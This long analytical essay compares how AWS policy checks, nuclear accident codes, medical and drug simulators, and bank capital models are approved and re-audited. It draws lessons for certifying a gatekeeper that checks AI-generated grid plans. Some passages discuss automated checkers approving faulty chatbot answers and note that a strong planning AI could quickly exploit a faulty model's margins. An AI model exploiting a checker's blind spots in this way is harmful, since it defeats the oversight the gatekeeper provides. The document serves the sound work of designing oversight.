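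Wrong approvals also increase with volume. At the 1.8% rate, a chatbot that gave 100,000 answers a year, 5% of them faulty, would have about 90 faulty answers approved, and one that gave a million would have about 900. A better review of the rules would lower the rate, but it would not prevent the wrong approvals that come from misreading employees' words.

### When the policy document changes

When a Zelkova customer edits an access policy, AWS only has to run the solver again, but a company that edits its handbook has changed the source of the model and must also audit the change. Suppose the company cuts the service requirement for parental leave from 12 months to six. AWS keeps each published version of the rules unchanged, so the system will keep checking answers against the old requirement until someone publishes a new version.

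An editor can import the new text and merge it with the existing rules. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* advises checking the result for conflicts and duplicates. If an old rule still excludes everyone with 12 months of service or less, an employee with eight months is now both eligible and ineligible, and every question about such a case returns Impossible. Automatic checks flag this conflict. Duplicate variables are harder to notice. The import may add *tenure* next to *monthsOfService*, and the translators may then use different ones, even in answers about other kinds of leave. An exception several pages away that depended on the old limit may produce no warning, as the first version of the Ryanair rules suggests.

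When a rule changes, reviewers need to read it, every rule that shares a variable with it, and the descriptions of those variables. AWS's quality report helps limit this reading by identifying groups of rules that share no variables with one another. Reviewers can then rerun the realistic questions for the whole policy, since a new variable may affect how the models translate questions on any subject. They should also regenerate the report that links each rule to the text.

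AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) reports that software has been able to do more of the policy editing since June 2026. According to HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the software proposes a change, runs the customer's saved tests, adjusts the change if they still fail, and presents the differences. The saved tests therefore act as a second specification. If a new policy allows leave after eight months but a saved test still expects the checker to reject it, the software may alter the new rule until it matches the old policy. Reviewers should correct the expected results before they run the software.

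AWS also suggests saving money by storing verdicts for identical questions. When the handbook changes, the company has to delete verdicts based on the old rules, or the chatbot will keep refusing leave to people who now qualify. A change in the law is harder to catch because it can alter what employees are owed while the handbook stays the same. The checker will keep approving answers that match the handbook until somebody who knows the law updates it.

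## Nuclear safety codes approved once and cited in many licences

US nuclear plants rely on shared models of how uranium fuel behaves when a reactor loses its cooling water. A vendor writes a computer program, called a code, that predicts how such an accident would unfold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reviews the code once, and many plants then cite the approval in their own licences. Regulators of medical devices and banks also approve models for repeated use, but the nuclear codes are closer to the grid model because they describe a large physical system that changes with use.

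The most closely watched result is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube that holds the fuel pellets. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the cladding heats up until emergency pumps flood the reactor. Each plant must show by calculation that the peak would not exceed 2,200°F.

### One review, many citations

Vendors and groups of plant owners submit their codes in documents called topical reports. Under the NRC's staff instructions, *Topical Report Process* (2022), a report should cover a safety subject that reviewers can judge separately from any one licence application, apply to several plants or requests, and make later reviews more efficient.

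Most sponsors meet the staff before submitting a report. The staff then plan the work, check that the report is complete, and draft an evaluation with "holes" where they lack information. They send the sponsor questions, fill the holes with the answers, and issue a final evaluation. The sponsor produces an approved edition with "-A" added to its title, and the staff check that its text matches what they accepted. Plants can then cite that edition.

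Reviewing a complex new code typically takes up to two years. The staff aim to review a simpler one within a year. They plan six months for a minor revision of an existing report, though it may take twelve. If the old evaluation needs no changes, as when a report passes to a new vendor, they only confirm it. In calendar time, a minor revision therefore takes a quarter to half as long as a full review.

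Plants may also have to wait because the regulator is busy. Drake (2016), in *NRC Revision Initiative to the Topical Report Process (LIC-500)*, counted about 70 topical reports in progress and said the agency had historically given them low priority. Some staff had also moved to work arising from the Fukushima accident. Holonich, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *TR Modernization Process Update*, wrote that budgets had historically not covered the need.

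### The price of a review

Sponsors pay the full cost of a review. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate for staff time at $337 an hour. For applications that the agency accepts from October 2026, it also caps the bill for one topical report at $3,196,000, unless the applicant causes substantial extra work. The cap covers only reports from plant owners and licence applicants. The agency refused some commenters' requests to extend it to vendors.

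If the whole bill were staff time, the cap would cover about 9,500 hours, or more than six years of one employee's productive time. The agency set its caps to cover the range of past reviews, so many reviews should cost less than the cap. One full-time reviewer for two years would cost about $1 million. Reviewing a complex accident code therefore probably costs between $1 million and $3 million, on top of what the vendor spends to build and calibrate the code.

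Each plant must then show that its design and fuel lie within the approved range, and that it meets the "limitations and conditions" in the staff's evaluation. For example, the staff might approve a code only for certain fuel designs. These are output-specific assumptions, like the grid plan's premise about which lines are in service. According to the NRC's *Topical Reports* page, if an application meets all the limitations and conditions, the staff will not review the subject again. According to an NRC page archived in about 2009, the staff should be able to approve a fully compliant request as soon as the public notice period ends.

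The 2026 schedule lists no separate price for adopting an approved code, but its caps on three kinds of licence change suggest a range. The table divides the cost of one review at the full cap among 34 reactors, the number that used one vendor's models in the case described below, and compares the result with 34 separate reviews at the same price.

| Change to an operating plant's licence | Cap on the fee | Fee plus share of the code review | Saving against separate reviews |
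|---|---|---|---|
| Standard change that follows the streamlined process | $59,000 | $153,000 | 95% |
| Other standard change | $824,000 | $918,000 | 71% |
| Most other changes | $2,185,000 | $2,279,000 | 29% |

The shared review pays for itself with two plants in the first two rows and with four in the last. Each plant's share of the code review is only $94,000, so sharing it among more plants would save little. A simpler plant-specific review would save far more. The fees also leave out what each plant pays engineers to run the code and document that it meets the conditions, so the real saving is smaller.

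The caps for whole reactor designs allow a similar calculation. Certifying a new standard design costs up to $33.6 million. An application to build and run a plant costs up to $30.1 million, or up to $21.0 million if it cites a certified design. At these caps, citing the design saves $9.1 million per plant, so the savings exceed the cost of certification after four plants. An amendment to a certified design costs up to $9.1 million, or 27% of the original review, which is close to the quarter assumed for each revision of the grid model. Small amendments should cost much less.

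### Adding up small changes

After a code is approved, vendors find programming errors in it, and plants change their fuel or equipment. Section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations, available online in the eCFR, requires plant owners to report, at least once a year, every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If the effect is significant, they must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

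A single change is significant if it moves the calculated peak by more than 50°F. So is a series of smaller ones whose sizes, ignoring direction, add up to more than that:

$$\sum_i |\Delta T_i| > 50\,^{\circ}\mathrm{F}$$

Suppose a plant's last accepted analysis gave a peak of 2,040°F, and the owner then found three things to change.

| Change | Effect | Calculated peak | Running total of sizes |
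|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected programming error | +18°F | 2,058°F | 18°F |
| Better data on the emergency pumps | −15°F | 2,043°F | 33°F |
| New fuel design | +20°F | 2,063°F | 53°F |

The peak has risen by only 23°F and is still 137°F below the limit. But the third change takes the running total past 50°F, so the owner has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule. Counting increases and decreases alike makes sense because each effect is an estimate. If the 15°F reduction turned out to be wrong, the peak would be 2,078°F. The total measures how far the plant's calculation has moved from the one that reviewers accepted, even when the changes cancel out.

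A grid operator could use the same method. After each revision, engineers could work out how much the calculated load on each critical line had changed, add the size of that change to a running total for the line, and order a full re-audit once any line's total passed, say, 30 MW. This measures a revision by its effect instead of by the number of lines of code edited.

A single total can still miss important changes in other quantities. An NRC (2014) proposal to revise section 50.46 also covered reporting for a second quantity, the amount of cladding that reacts chemically during the accident. The total also includes only errors that somebody has found and estimated, so an effect missing from the code from the beginning adds nothing to it.

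### The fuel that ran hotter than the codes predicted

Several approved codes omitted thermal conductivity degradation, the decline in a fuel pellet's ability to conduct heat as the fuel burns. Radiation damages the pellet and waste products build up in it, which makes it harder for heat to pass through the pellet and the cladding to the water. The pellet therefore runs hotter at the same power, and if the cooling water escapes, it has more stored heat to give to the cladding.

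The effect grows with burnup, the energy the fuel has produced per tonne of uranium. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), the transcript of a meeting between staff and the agency's outside advisers, gives a rule of thumb of 58°F for every 10 gigawatt-days per tonne. At the licensing limit of 62 gigawatt-days per tonne, the fuel would be about 360°F hotter than a code without the effect predicts. The cladding would heat up by a different amount, depending on the accident.

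When the agency approved the older codes, the evidence for the effect was inconclusive. Direct measurements of fuel temperature came from the Halden research reactor in Norway, and before 1990 the publicly available ones went no higher than a burnup of about 40 gigawatt-days. Measurements in the 1990s clearly showed that the effect was real. Meanwhile, plants were leaving fuel in their reactors for longer, which took them outside the conditions that the codes' developers had been able to test. According to an NRC research letter, burnups by the mid-1990s were twice what the agency had expected when it wrote the accident rules.

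The codes' agreement with other data helped to hide the fault. Burning fuel produces gas, and hotter fuel releases more of it into the tube. Developers could measure this gas by puncturing used fuel rods. Because the codes' fuel temperatures were too low, developers raised the assumed rate of gas escape until the predicted total matched the measurements. This corrected the gas predictions but left the fuel temperature and stored heat wrong. Ken Geelhood, who works on the agency's own fuel code, said that correcting the conductivity in that code also meant changing four or five settings in its gas model. A monitor that compared only the gas with the predictions would not have detected the fault.

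The NRC had also given vendors a reason to make their models less cautious when it amended section 50.46 in 1988 to allow realistic models. It explained that the prescribed methods were highly conservative and that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than calculated. The extra caution in an old method can make up for an effect it omits, but a realistic model has less room for omissions. By 2013 vendors had found that some of their calculations were still conservative without the missing effect, while others needed a correction.

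### From the first notice to new analyses

The agency alerted the industry in Information Notice 2009-23, dated October 8, 2009, in an NRC index. Little seems to have changed for the next two years. In December 2011 the vendor Westinghouse told the agency that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature at one plant by more than 100°F, twice the threshold for a prompt report. The agency issued a second warning, Information Notice 2011-21, on December 13, according to the NRC's *Information Notices* page.

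In February 2012 the NRC sent formal requests for analysis to the owners of 11 reactors. According to an NRC press release, it chose them because all 11 used Westinghouse's realistic models and had reported peak temperatures above 2,000°F, so a correction could take them close to or past the 2,200°F limit. Another 23 reactors that used Westinghouse models received copies for information. An NRC email gives Watts Bar 1 as an example of a plant that used the same kind of methods but had a calculated peak below 2,000°F. The owners of the 11 reactors had about a month, until March 19, to reply. The staff said they would recommend limits on a plant's operation if its answer didn't show that it met the rules.

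By February 2013 the agency had received 50 to 60 reports from across the industry, with estimated effects ranging from nothing to 200 or 300 degrees. A plant with a calculated peak of 2,050°F could take a 100-degree correction and stay under the limit, but a 200-degree one would put it at 2,250°F unless its owner ran the fuel at lower power or found an offsetting reduction elsewhere in the calculation. The press release warned that plants might exceed the limit but did not name any that had. The corrections were all to calculated temperatures, since no US reactor had a major loss-of-coolant accident in those years.

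Full new analyses took much longer than the first estimates. Several owners had promised them for 2015, 2016 or 2017, six to eight years after the first notice and more than 20 years after the first clear measurements, and owners could still change those commitments. Christopher Jackson of the NRC staff told the advisers that a 20-degree effect did not justify ordering a plant to act before 2016 or 2017, but that he might act more forcefully on a 200-degree effect.

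That was a reasonable way to ration expensive work. Vendors first estimated the effect, and some added a penalty to the old code's results. The plants with the least margin had to answer before the others, and the full analyses could wait for better codes. Westinghouse, for example, was about to submit a replacement for its fuel code, and the staff hoped to approve the new code by 2015.

### Approvals that nobody could easily withdraw

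Paul Clifford, also of the NRC staff, told the advisers that the root cause was the continued use of old codes well beyond their suitable range. The agency had allowed fuel to reach 62 gigawatt-days when it had temperature data only up to 40. He said one could argue that it shouldn't have. Withdrawing an approval was difficult because plants' licences cited the codes and plant owners used them at every refuelling.

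Owners also had little reason to change. Switching to a new code means a licence amendment and new analyses, while the old code remains acceptable until someone objects. Michael Corradini, one of the advisers, suspected that staying with the old codes was a business decision. He warned that finding errors sooner would achieve little if the rest of the process still took 10 to 15 years. Clifford's staff had started asking vendors to include a plan for retiring the old code with each new submission.

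Reactors that use GE fuel had an easier route because their licences cite one general document that GE amends regularly. Once the agency approves an amendment, all these plants can use it without changing their licences. A correction therefore reaches all of them at once, as would a new mistake.

To avoid a repeat, the agency approved PRIME, GE's newer fuel code, on the condition that the company send a letter every five years listing new data and showing whether the code's predictions and uncertainties still hold. The advisers disagreed about the condition. Sam Armijo feared that the staff would receive "mountains" of trivial material, and Graham Wallis said it might discourage research, because each discovery would create more work. William Shack replied that if nothing had changed, the company could simply say so. Shack's answer is persuasive on cost, because a letter is far cheaper than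 a new review. But the letter doesn't oblige anyone to fix anything, and the staff still have to decide how to respond to unfavourable data.

The alternative was a sunset clause, under which an approval expires after a fixed time. International reviewers had recommended that the agency consider one. Armijo accepted the idea but wanted a much longer interval than five years, partly because new evidence comes slowly. Testing a rod in the Halden reactor can take seven or eight years. Wallis suggested 20 years, which would force a new generation of regulators to learn what was in the code and why.

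A five-yearly letter could report new data, while a 20-year expiry would also force a review of assumptions that nobody questions any more. The expiry alone would have been too slow for thermal conductivity, because a code approved in 1985 would have kept its approval until 2005, more than a decade after the measurements that contradicted it.

### What a gatekeeper could copy

If the 34 reactors each used an approved code when they refuelled, once every 18 months, they would use it about 450 times in 20 years. The grid planner produces that many plans in about a day and a half. At the full cap, the code review would cost about $7,000 a use, while a separate review might cost millions. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that a shared audit can pay for itself over a few dozen users, but it doesn't show what happens over a hundred thousand outputs a year, where nobody can look at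 each one.

Plant engineers can spend weeks on one application and may notice if a condition doesn't fit. A gatekeeper has only minutes, so its limits have to be ones that a program can check. Many would be, since checking that fuel is below 62 gigawatt-days or that demand is below 5,000 MW takes one comparison. But a gatekeeper in a nuclear plant would have enforced the limit of 62 and still accepted fuel far beyond the old temperature data, which stopped at 40. A better design would record both the highest value the auditors approved and the highest value anyone had measured for each limit. Everyone who relied on the code could then have seen the gap between 40 and 62.

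The agency's staff could pick the 11 reactors because every plant had already reported its calculated peak. The same method would also work for the grid, and software could apply it faster. The grid's certificates could record how close each of the 1,000 standing emergency plans came to a limit. An operator who learned that a cable model was wrong by up to 60 MW could then suspend every plan with less than 60 MW of margin on the affected lines and keep the rest in service while engineers corrected the model.

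The regulator's patience is less suitable for planning AIs. A reactor's margin matters only in a rare accident, so a plant with plenty of margin could safely wait several years for a new analysis. A planning AI may use the margin on a power line every day. Clifford also thought it was unwise to let plants use fuel more aggressively based on the old codes. Longer-burning fuel was worth money, so owners moved into the region where those codes were wrong, but this took them years. A strong planner could reach the equivalent region of a faulty grid model within days, long before the first five-yearly letter was due.

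## Medical simulators and bank models approved for a stated use

A regulator that approves a model also has to decide what people may use it for. Nuclear regulators do this for accident codes by attaching limitations and conditions to each approval. Regulators of medical devices, medicines and banks have defined approved uses in other ways. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a diabetes simulator as a substitute for animal trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved a drug simulator for three narrowly worded predictions. European banking supervisors let a bank apply an approved model to every loan of the types it covers. Approving a narrower use leaves fewer ways for the approval to be wrong, but each user may then have to prove more on their own.

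### Testing insulin algorithms on virtual patients

In type 1 diabetes the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas replaces some of it automatically, using a sensor to measure glucose, an algorithm to choose a dose and a pump to deliver it. Too much insulin can kill, so developers used to test their algorithms on animals before people.

In 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, in place of those animal trials. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, Kovatchev and colleagues created 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, by drawing the model's parameters from distributions that describe real people with the disease. Each virtual patient is a set of equations for digestion, glucose and insulin, with its own parameter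 values. The simulator also imitates the errors of real sensors and pumps.

To test an algorithm, a developer chooses a schedule of meals. The simulator computes a virtual patient's glucose and adds some sensor error, and the algorithm responds to that reading with a dose. The simulator then computes the dose's effect, and the cycle repeats. *Diabetes Technology* reports that a simulated day takes under two seconds, so a day for all 300 patients would take less than ten minutes. The same article recommends the simulator for trying extreme situations, checking that an algorithm is stable and discarding poor designs, but warns that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people.

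An algorithm that passed therefore went on to a trial in people, where doctors could still catch a mistake in the simulator. A grid plan certified by a gatekeeper gets no such trial, because it takes effect within minutes of being accepted.

### What the early versions left out

The FDA accepted the simulator for certain insulin treatments, including artificial pancreas systems, insulin analogues (modified forms of insulin) and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. The 2013 revision added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. But neither the 2008 nor the 2013 version let a patient's insulin sensitivity vary during the day or included the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose early in the morning, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. As a result, the same meal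 produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner.

Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 8 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and one for every 12 grams at dinner. A 72-gram meal then takes nine units in the morning and six in the evening. An algorithm that always gave nine units for that meal would do well on a virtual patient whose breakfast sensitivity lasted all day, but it would give the real patient 50% more than they needed at dinner. A good algorithm would correct some of this from the sensor readings, but the old simulator couldn't show whether it would do so in time.

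Visentin and colleagues fixed this in a 2018 version that added daily variation in insulin sensitivity, the dawn phenomenon, several types of insulin and a new model of sensor error. They calibrated it with an experiment that used three chemical tracers to follow a meal through the body, and its glucose curves over a day came close to those of real patients. The comparison of glargine and degludec describes the change as an extension of the domain of validity from one meal to several. That comparison required a further extension, a model of how the body absorbs degludec, a long-acting insulin, built using data from patients who had taken it.

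Researchers reused the simulator widely, but often not in its latest version. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* reports that dozens of academic groups have used it. The article's experiments used an open-source version because the proprietary one accepts only algorithms written for a particular commercial program. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes tests of systems that patients assemble themselves. The commercial version supplies 30 virtual patients by default for such tests. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (2022) used commercial version 3.2 several years after the daily rhythms became available. According to the paper, version 3.2 ignores those rhythms, which could limit what simulations of several meals mean.

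Smaller cohorts are more likely to miss rare harms. If an algorithm harms one patient in 100, and the virtual patients are random draws from the population, a test on 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one who is harmed. With 30 patients the chance is 26%, and with the ten virtual adults in the glucose-forecasting study it is about 10%.

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) tested its algorithm on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source Python reimplementation of an FDA-approved simulator. It cites the FDA's approval of the original as support for the simulator's reliability, but that approval doesn't show that the reimplementation gives the same results. This is tolerable in an academic paper, because a device still has to pass human trials, but it would be a serious fault in a gatekeeper.

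### A drug simulator with three approved uses

The EMA's approval of Simcyp was much narrower. Simcyp, from Certara, simulates how a drug moves through the body's organs and how the liver and gut break it down. A family of enzymes called CYPs does much of that breakdown. If one drug blocks the enzyme that removes another, the second drug builds up in the blood, sometimes to a dangerous level. Companies test for this in volunteers, but they can't test every pair of drugs.

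In July 2025 the EMA's medicines committee qualified version 19 of Simcyp to predict the average size of such interactions. The EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) covers three uses, and each relies on a clinical study that the company has already done.

| What the company wants to predict | What it must have measured in people |
|---|---|
| How weak and moderate blockers of an enzyme affect its new drug | How a strong blocker of the same enzyme affects it |
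| How its new drug, by competing for an enzyme, affects other drugs | How it affects one drug that depends heavily on that enzyme |
| How its new drug, by disabling an enzyme, affects other drugs | The same |

The qualification applies to healthy Caucasian adults who take the drug intravenously, or by mouth while fasting. It covers only certain CYP enzymes. It excludes drugs that increase the amount of an enzyme, interactions involving the proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells, and technical verification of the software.

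Some of these limits appeared during the review. In slides that Certara (2024) prepared for a meeting with the agency, the first use was to predict the "effects" of weaker blockers, but the final text has "average inhibitory effects". The agency had found that Simcyp understated how much interactions vary between people by about a factor of two, and it left out predictions of that variation. Certara also removed the more complicated interactions from the set of clinical studies supporting its application.

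Review took a long time even though many companies already knew the program. Certara's *Quantification of the Effects of Investigational Drugs as Victims or Perpetrators*, an 88-page draft briefing book, is dated 16 December 2022, two years and seven months before the committee's decision. In between, the agency sent at least three lists of issues. One was about how Certara measured accuracy. Certara had reported the share of predictions that fell within a given factor of the observed result. For drugs that compete for an enzyme, 98% of predictions of total exposure were within a factor of two, but only 73% were within a factor of 1.25. The agency objected that this measure treated small, uncertain studies like large ones. After a long exchange, the two sides settled on a statistical analysis that weights each study appropriately.

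### Pricing the model's error into each use

The result is a measured error that every user can apply. For competing drugs, Simcyp's predictions were on average 5.8% too high, with a spread of 18%. For drugs that disable an enzyme, the figures were 4.2% and 25%.

Suppose Simcyp predicts that a new drug will raise the level of another by a factor of 1.5, and that the second drug is safe up to a factor of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a spread of 18% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.179. For competing drugs, the chance that the true average exceeds the limit is about

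$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 2-\ln(1.5/1.058)}{0.179}\right)\approx 3\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a drug that disables the enzyme, the same calculation gives 9%. If a company accepted at most a 5% risk, it could rely on predictions up to about 1.58 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. The EMA's own graphs also allow for uncertainty in the error figures, so its limits would be a little stricter.

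A gatekeeper could usefully follow this pattern. Power engineers may be unable to guarantee a bound on the error of a flow calculation, but they can often measure the error against past records, and the gatekeeper could then require a margin that matches it. The EMA's figures also average over unequal evidence. The agency pooled studies of all the enzymes, but 93 of them concern CYP3A4 and CYP3A5 and only 17 concern CYP2C8. It advises extra caution where there are few data. A grid model that engineers had tested mostly in mild weather would deserve the same caution in a heatwave.

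### New versions and new drugs

The qualification does not pass automatically to later versions of Simcyp. A company that uses a later version has to show that the uses, the scope and the set of comparison studies still match those in the qualification. If they do, it may not have to justify the statistical method again, but it may have to rerun the analysis and report new error figures. The agency published the scripts for the analysis. In terms of the cost formula, the company has to do a re-check but can skip most of a re-audit.

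The approved version of the Simcyp Simulator was already several releases old on the day of its approval. The EMA's *Additional requests for qualification opinion* (2025) lists features for versions 22, 23 and 24, including new and updated drug files. Certara had prepared for this. *Assessing cross version Simcyp Simulator prediction performance using a bioequivalence framework*, by Jamei, Brochot and colleagues, compared predictions across versions to support the qualification.

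Each drug's sponsor, the company that applies to sell it, must still measure the drug's chemistry and its behavior in the laboratory, and give single and repeated doses to healthy volunteers. It must build a model of the drug that normally predicts blood levels to within a factor of 1.25, and check that model against the required interaction study. It must also argue that the case falls within the approved scope and that Simcyp is accurate enough for the decision at hand. The sponsor no longer has to "re-establish the credibility of the platform", as Certara (2025) put it when announcing the approval. It may also avoid some further clinical studies with weaker blockers.

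During the public consultation, Bristol Myers Squibb asked for guidance on other populations and a looser accuracy standard in some circumstances, and Novartis asked which genetic variants of the enzymes were in scope. The EMA's *Overview of comments received on the draft Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) records that the agency left the population and the accuracy standard unchanged. It told Novartis that it could make no statement about Simcyp's performance in particular groups, and suggested that companies could raise such questions in later qualifications or individual applications.

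### Bank models that cover every loan

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. With a supervisor's permission, a large bank may use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. It can then use the approved model on every new loan of the same type. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for the EU, states that such lending does not count as an extension of the model. The supervisor does not review individual loans, so the cost of approval is spread across all the loans the model covers.

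Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to a bank's model into those that need permission, those that need two months' notice, and those that the bank can report afterwards. The sorting depends on a list of kinds of change and a set of numerical thresholds. A change needs permission if it cuts the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit by 1.5%, or the risk-weighted assets that the model covers by 15%. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, publishes a copy of the rule for smaller changes, *Article 5 Changes to the IRB approach not considered material*. It requires notice if a change cuts the risk-weighted assets that the model covers by 5%.

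Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and one model covers €10 billion of them. For a change that isn't on the list of kinds that need more, the thresholds are as follows.

| The model's assets after the change | Effect on the model's total | Effect on the bank's total | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8.4 billion | −16% | −1.6% | Get permission |
| €9.2 billion | −8% | −0.8% | Give two months' notice |
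| €9.7 billion | −3% | −0.3% | Report it afterwards |
| €12 billion | +20% | +2% | Report it afterwards |

The bank rule counts only decreases, because those make the bank look safer and let it hold less capital, whereas the nuclear rule adds up changes in both directions. For a grid model, the equivalent changes are narrowing the range of futures or loosening a limit, the revisions that let new plans through without invalidating any proof. The rule's weakness is that an increase can also be a sign that a model has become unreliable.

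### Too many changes for the supervisors

After ten years, the EBA concluded that the rules required banks to send supervisors too many model changes for approval. Its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) reports that these requests were determining what supervisors worked on and leaving them less time to look into emerging risks. While banks waited for permission, sometimes for several years according to respondents, they kept using models they already knew how to improve.

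The EBA considered relying only on the numerical thresholds. That would have cut the number of changes that need permission by about 70%, so most changes had needed permission because of their type, not their measured effect. The EBA judged this cut too large. A fundamental change to how a model ranks borrowers may show its effect only at another stage of the business cycle, so it can look harmless in current figures. The EBA's draft therefore keeps a short list of changes that always need permission, including a complete redesign of a model. The EBA published the draft in March 2026 and was then to submit it to the European Commission for endorsement.

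A grid operator that ordered re-audits only after large changes in the calculated load on a line would have the same blind spot. A new method of forecasting demand might give nearly identical loads in May and very different ones on the coldest evening of the year. The operator would need its own short list of changes that require a re-audit, including any change to the forecasting method. The EBA's draft also requires notice before a bank drops a validation test or lowers a pass mark, and the grid operator's list could include changes to its tests.

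The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, responded differently. From 1 October 2026, it announced, banks could start using a materially changed model soon after submitting a complete application, as long as their own control staff had credibly confirmed that the model complied. If the new model gives lower risk weights, the ECB (2026) requires the bank to keep them at no less than 98% of the old ones until supervisors have investigated on site. For example, if a new model cuts the average risk weight on €10 billion of loans from 50% to 40%, the bank must use at least 49% until the investigation is done, so its risk-weighted assets fall by at most €100 million instead of €1 billion.

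Engineers could use almost the same approach for the grid. If a larger revision raised one line's limit from 1,000 to 1,050 MW, the operator could put the revision's corrections into service the same day but keep the gatekeeper at 1,000 MW on that line until the auditors agreed to the increase. This would limit the damage from a bad revision and delay only some of the benefit of a good one. It works less well for revisions that neither tighten nor relax the model as a whole, such as a new line that changes flows in both directions.

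### Auditing the bank models again

Before these reforms, the ECB carried out the largest re-audit of approved models described here, the Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ran from 2016 to 2021. After the financial crisis, supervisors had become worried that banks with similar risks were reporting very different capital needs. Between 2017 and 2019, teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Of these, 161 covered credit models, 31 covered market risk models and eight covered models of the risk that a trading partner fails.

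The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies, or about 29 per investigation, and rates about 30% of them as severe. The weakest part was the estimate of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults. In consumer and small-business lending, 95% of the investigations that examined this estimate produced at least one severe finding. Some deficiencies arose because national authorities had interpreted the same rules differently, so they had not all tested the same thing when they first approved the models.

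The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using the models, but it attached limitations to many of them, such as banning a model's use for certain loans or requiring an increase in its estimates. These limitations and the model changes the ECB approved during the review should add 12%, or about €275 billion, to the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models. At a minimum capital requirement of 8%, that increase requires €22 billion of capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points. Part of the increase in risk-weighted assets was an allowance for uncertainty, so the 12% doesn't directly measure how wrong the models had been.

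The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* explains that checking every approved credit model was not feasible. Investigators chose the models that covered the most money or seemed to perform worst, and reached 66% of the credit exposure in scope. The models covering the other 34% may have been better than average, but investigators did not recheck them.

The review's cost in euros is harder to establish than its scale. The ECB says on-site investigations take a lot of time, effort and money but are the most effective way to find weaknesses. Even before the review it had too few staff to handle banks' requests for model changes, so it moved people from other inspections, hired more, and relied heavily on consultants. In January 2018 it signed a contract with Deloitte for help with inspections and model investigations (ECB, 2018). Banks then had to fix the deficiencies, and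 only a quarter of the ECB's binding orders had deadlines of less than a year.

The teams completed 200 investigations in under three years, about 73 a year. In 2025 the ECB conducted 74, and banks' own requests for approval triggered more than 90% of them. At most seven began with a supervisor's concern. Revisions had taken up nearly all the re-auditing capacity, leaving little to check for drift. Both kinds of re-audit need the same scarce people, though the cost formula treats them as separate amounts of money. A grid operator whose power engineers spend every quarter approving revisions could easily let the scheduled re-audit slip, because missing it delays nobody's project.

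### Who does the work that a narrow approval leaves out

| | Approved use | What happens when the model changes | What each user must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes simulator | Replaces animal trials of certain insulin treatments | Researchers choose which version to run | Safety in human trials |
| Drug simulator | Three kinds of average interaction, in healthy adults | The approved error figures no longer apply automatically | Scope, laboratory data, a clinical study and sufficient accuracy |
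| Bank models | Every loan of the types covered | Permission, notice or a later report | Almost nothing for each loan |

The EMA's narrow wording leaves work to the sponsors, but most of what a sponsor must show concerns a molecule that didn't exist when the agency examined Simcyp, so no shared audit could have covered it. The same applies to a grid plan's premise about which lines are in service. The wording also kept the approval accurate, because it left out differences between patients, which the agency knew the simulator predicted badly. Had the approval covered them, every sponsor who relied on it would have inherited the same error.

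A narrow approved use is wasteful, though, when several sponsors must make the same argument. For instance, each company that wants to predict interactions in Asian patients has to justify doing so separately, although the evidence about the simulated population would largely be the same. Suppose extending the qualification to one more population costs €1 million and each separate justification costs €150,000. The extension would pay for itself with the seventh application. The agency can't know in advance which extensions will be popular, so it makes sense to start narrow and widen the approved use when the same justification keeps appearing.

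A narrow approval also needs someone to check that each use falls within its limits. The EMA's assessors can do this because they already read a file for each application. An engineer who spent ten minutes checking each grid plan, at £60 an hour, would add £10 to its cost and take twice as long as the grid allows. As with the nuclear codes, a gatekeeper would need conditions that a program can check.

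Many of the EMA's conditions are of that kind, such as the software version, the enzyme and the patient's age group. Others take judgement, such as whether Simcyp is accurate enough for a given decision. Auditors can sometimes make that judgement once and express it as a number. For example, if the safe limit is 2, they could let a company rely on predictions up to 1.58, and checking a prediction would then take a comparison instead of a discussion of accuracy. The grid's auditors could likewise decide how much margin to require on each line, and the gatekeeper could apply it to all 105,120 plans without further work from the auditors.

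The bank approvals avoid work at each use, but because they are broad, supervisors have much more to examine when they re-audit. The difference is partly due to what the models describe. The way a healthy adult's liver handles a drug changes little in ten years, so a company could keep using version 19 of Simcyp for its three uses long after newer versions appeared. Borrowers change with the economy, so a bank's model would gradually become less accurate if left alone, even if the bank never lent outside the approved types. Approving a model for a narrow use guards against people stretching the approval, but conditions can still change within that use. Grids are more like lending in this way, so a narrowly approved grid model would still need monitors and scheduled re-audits.
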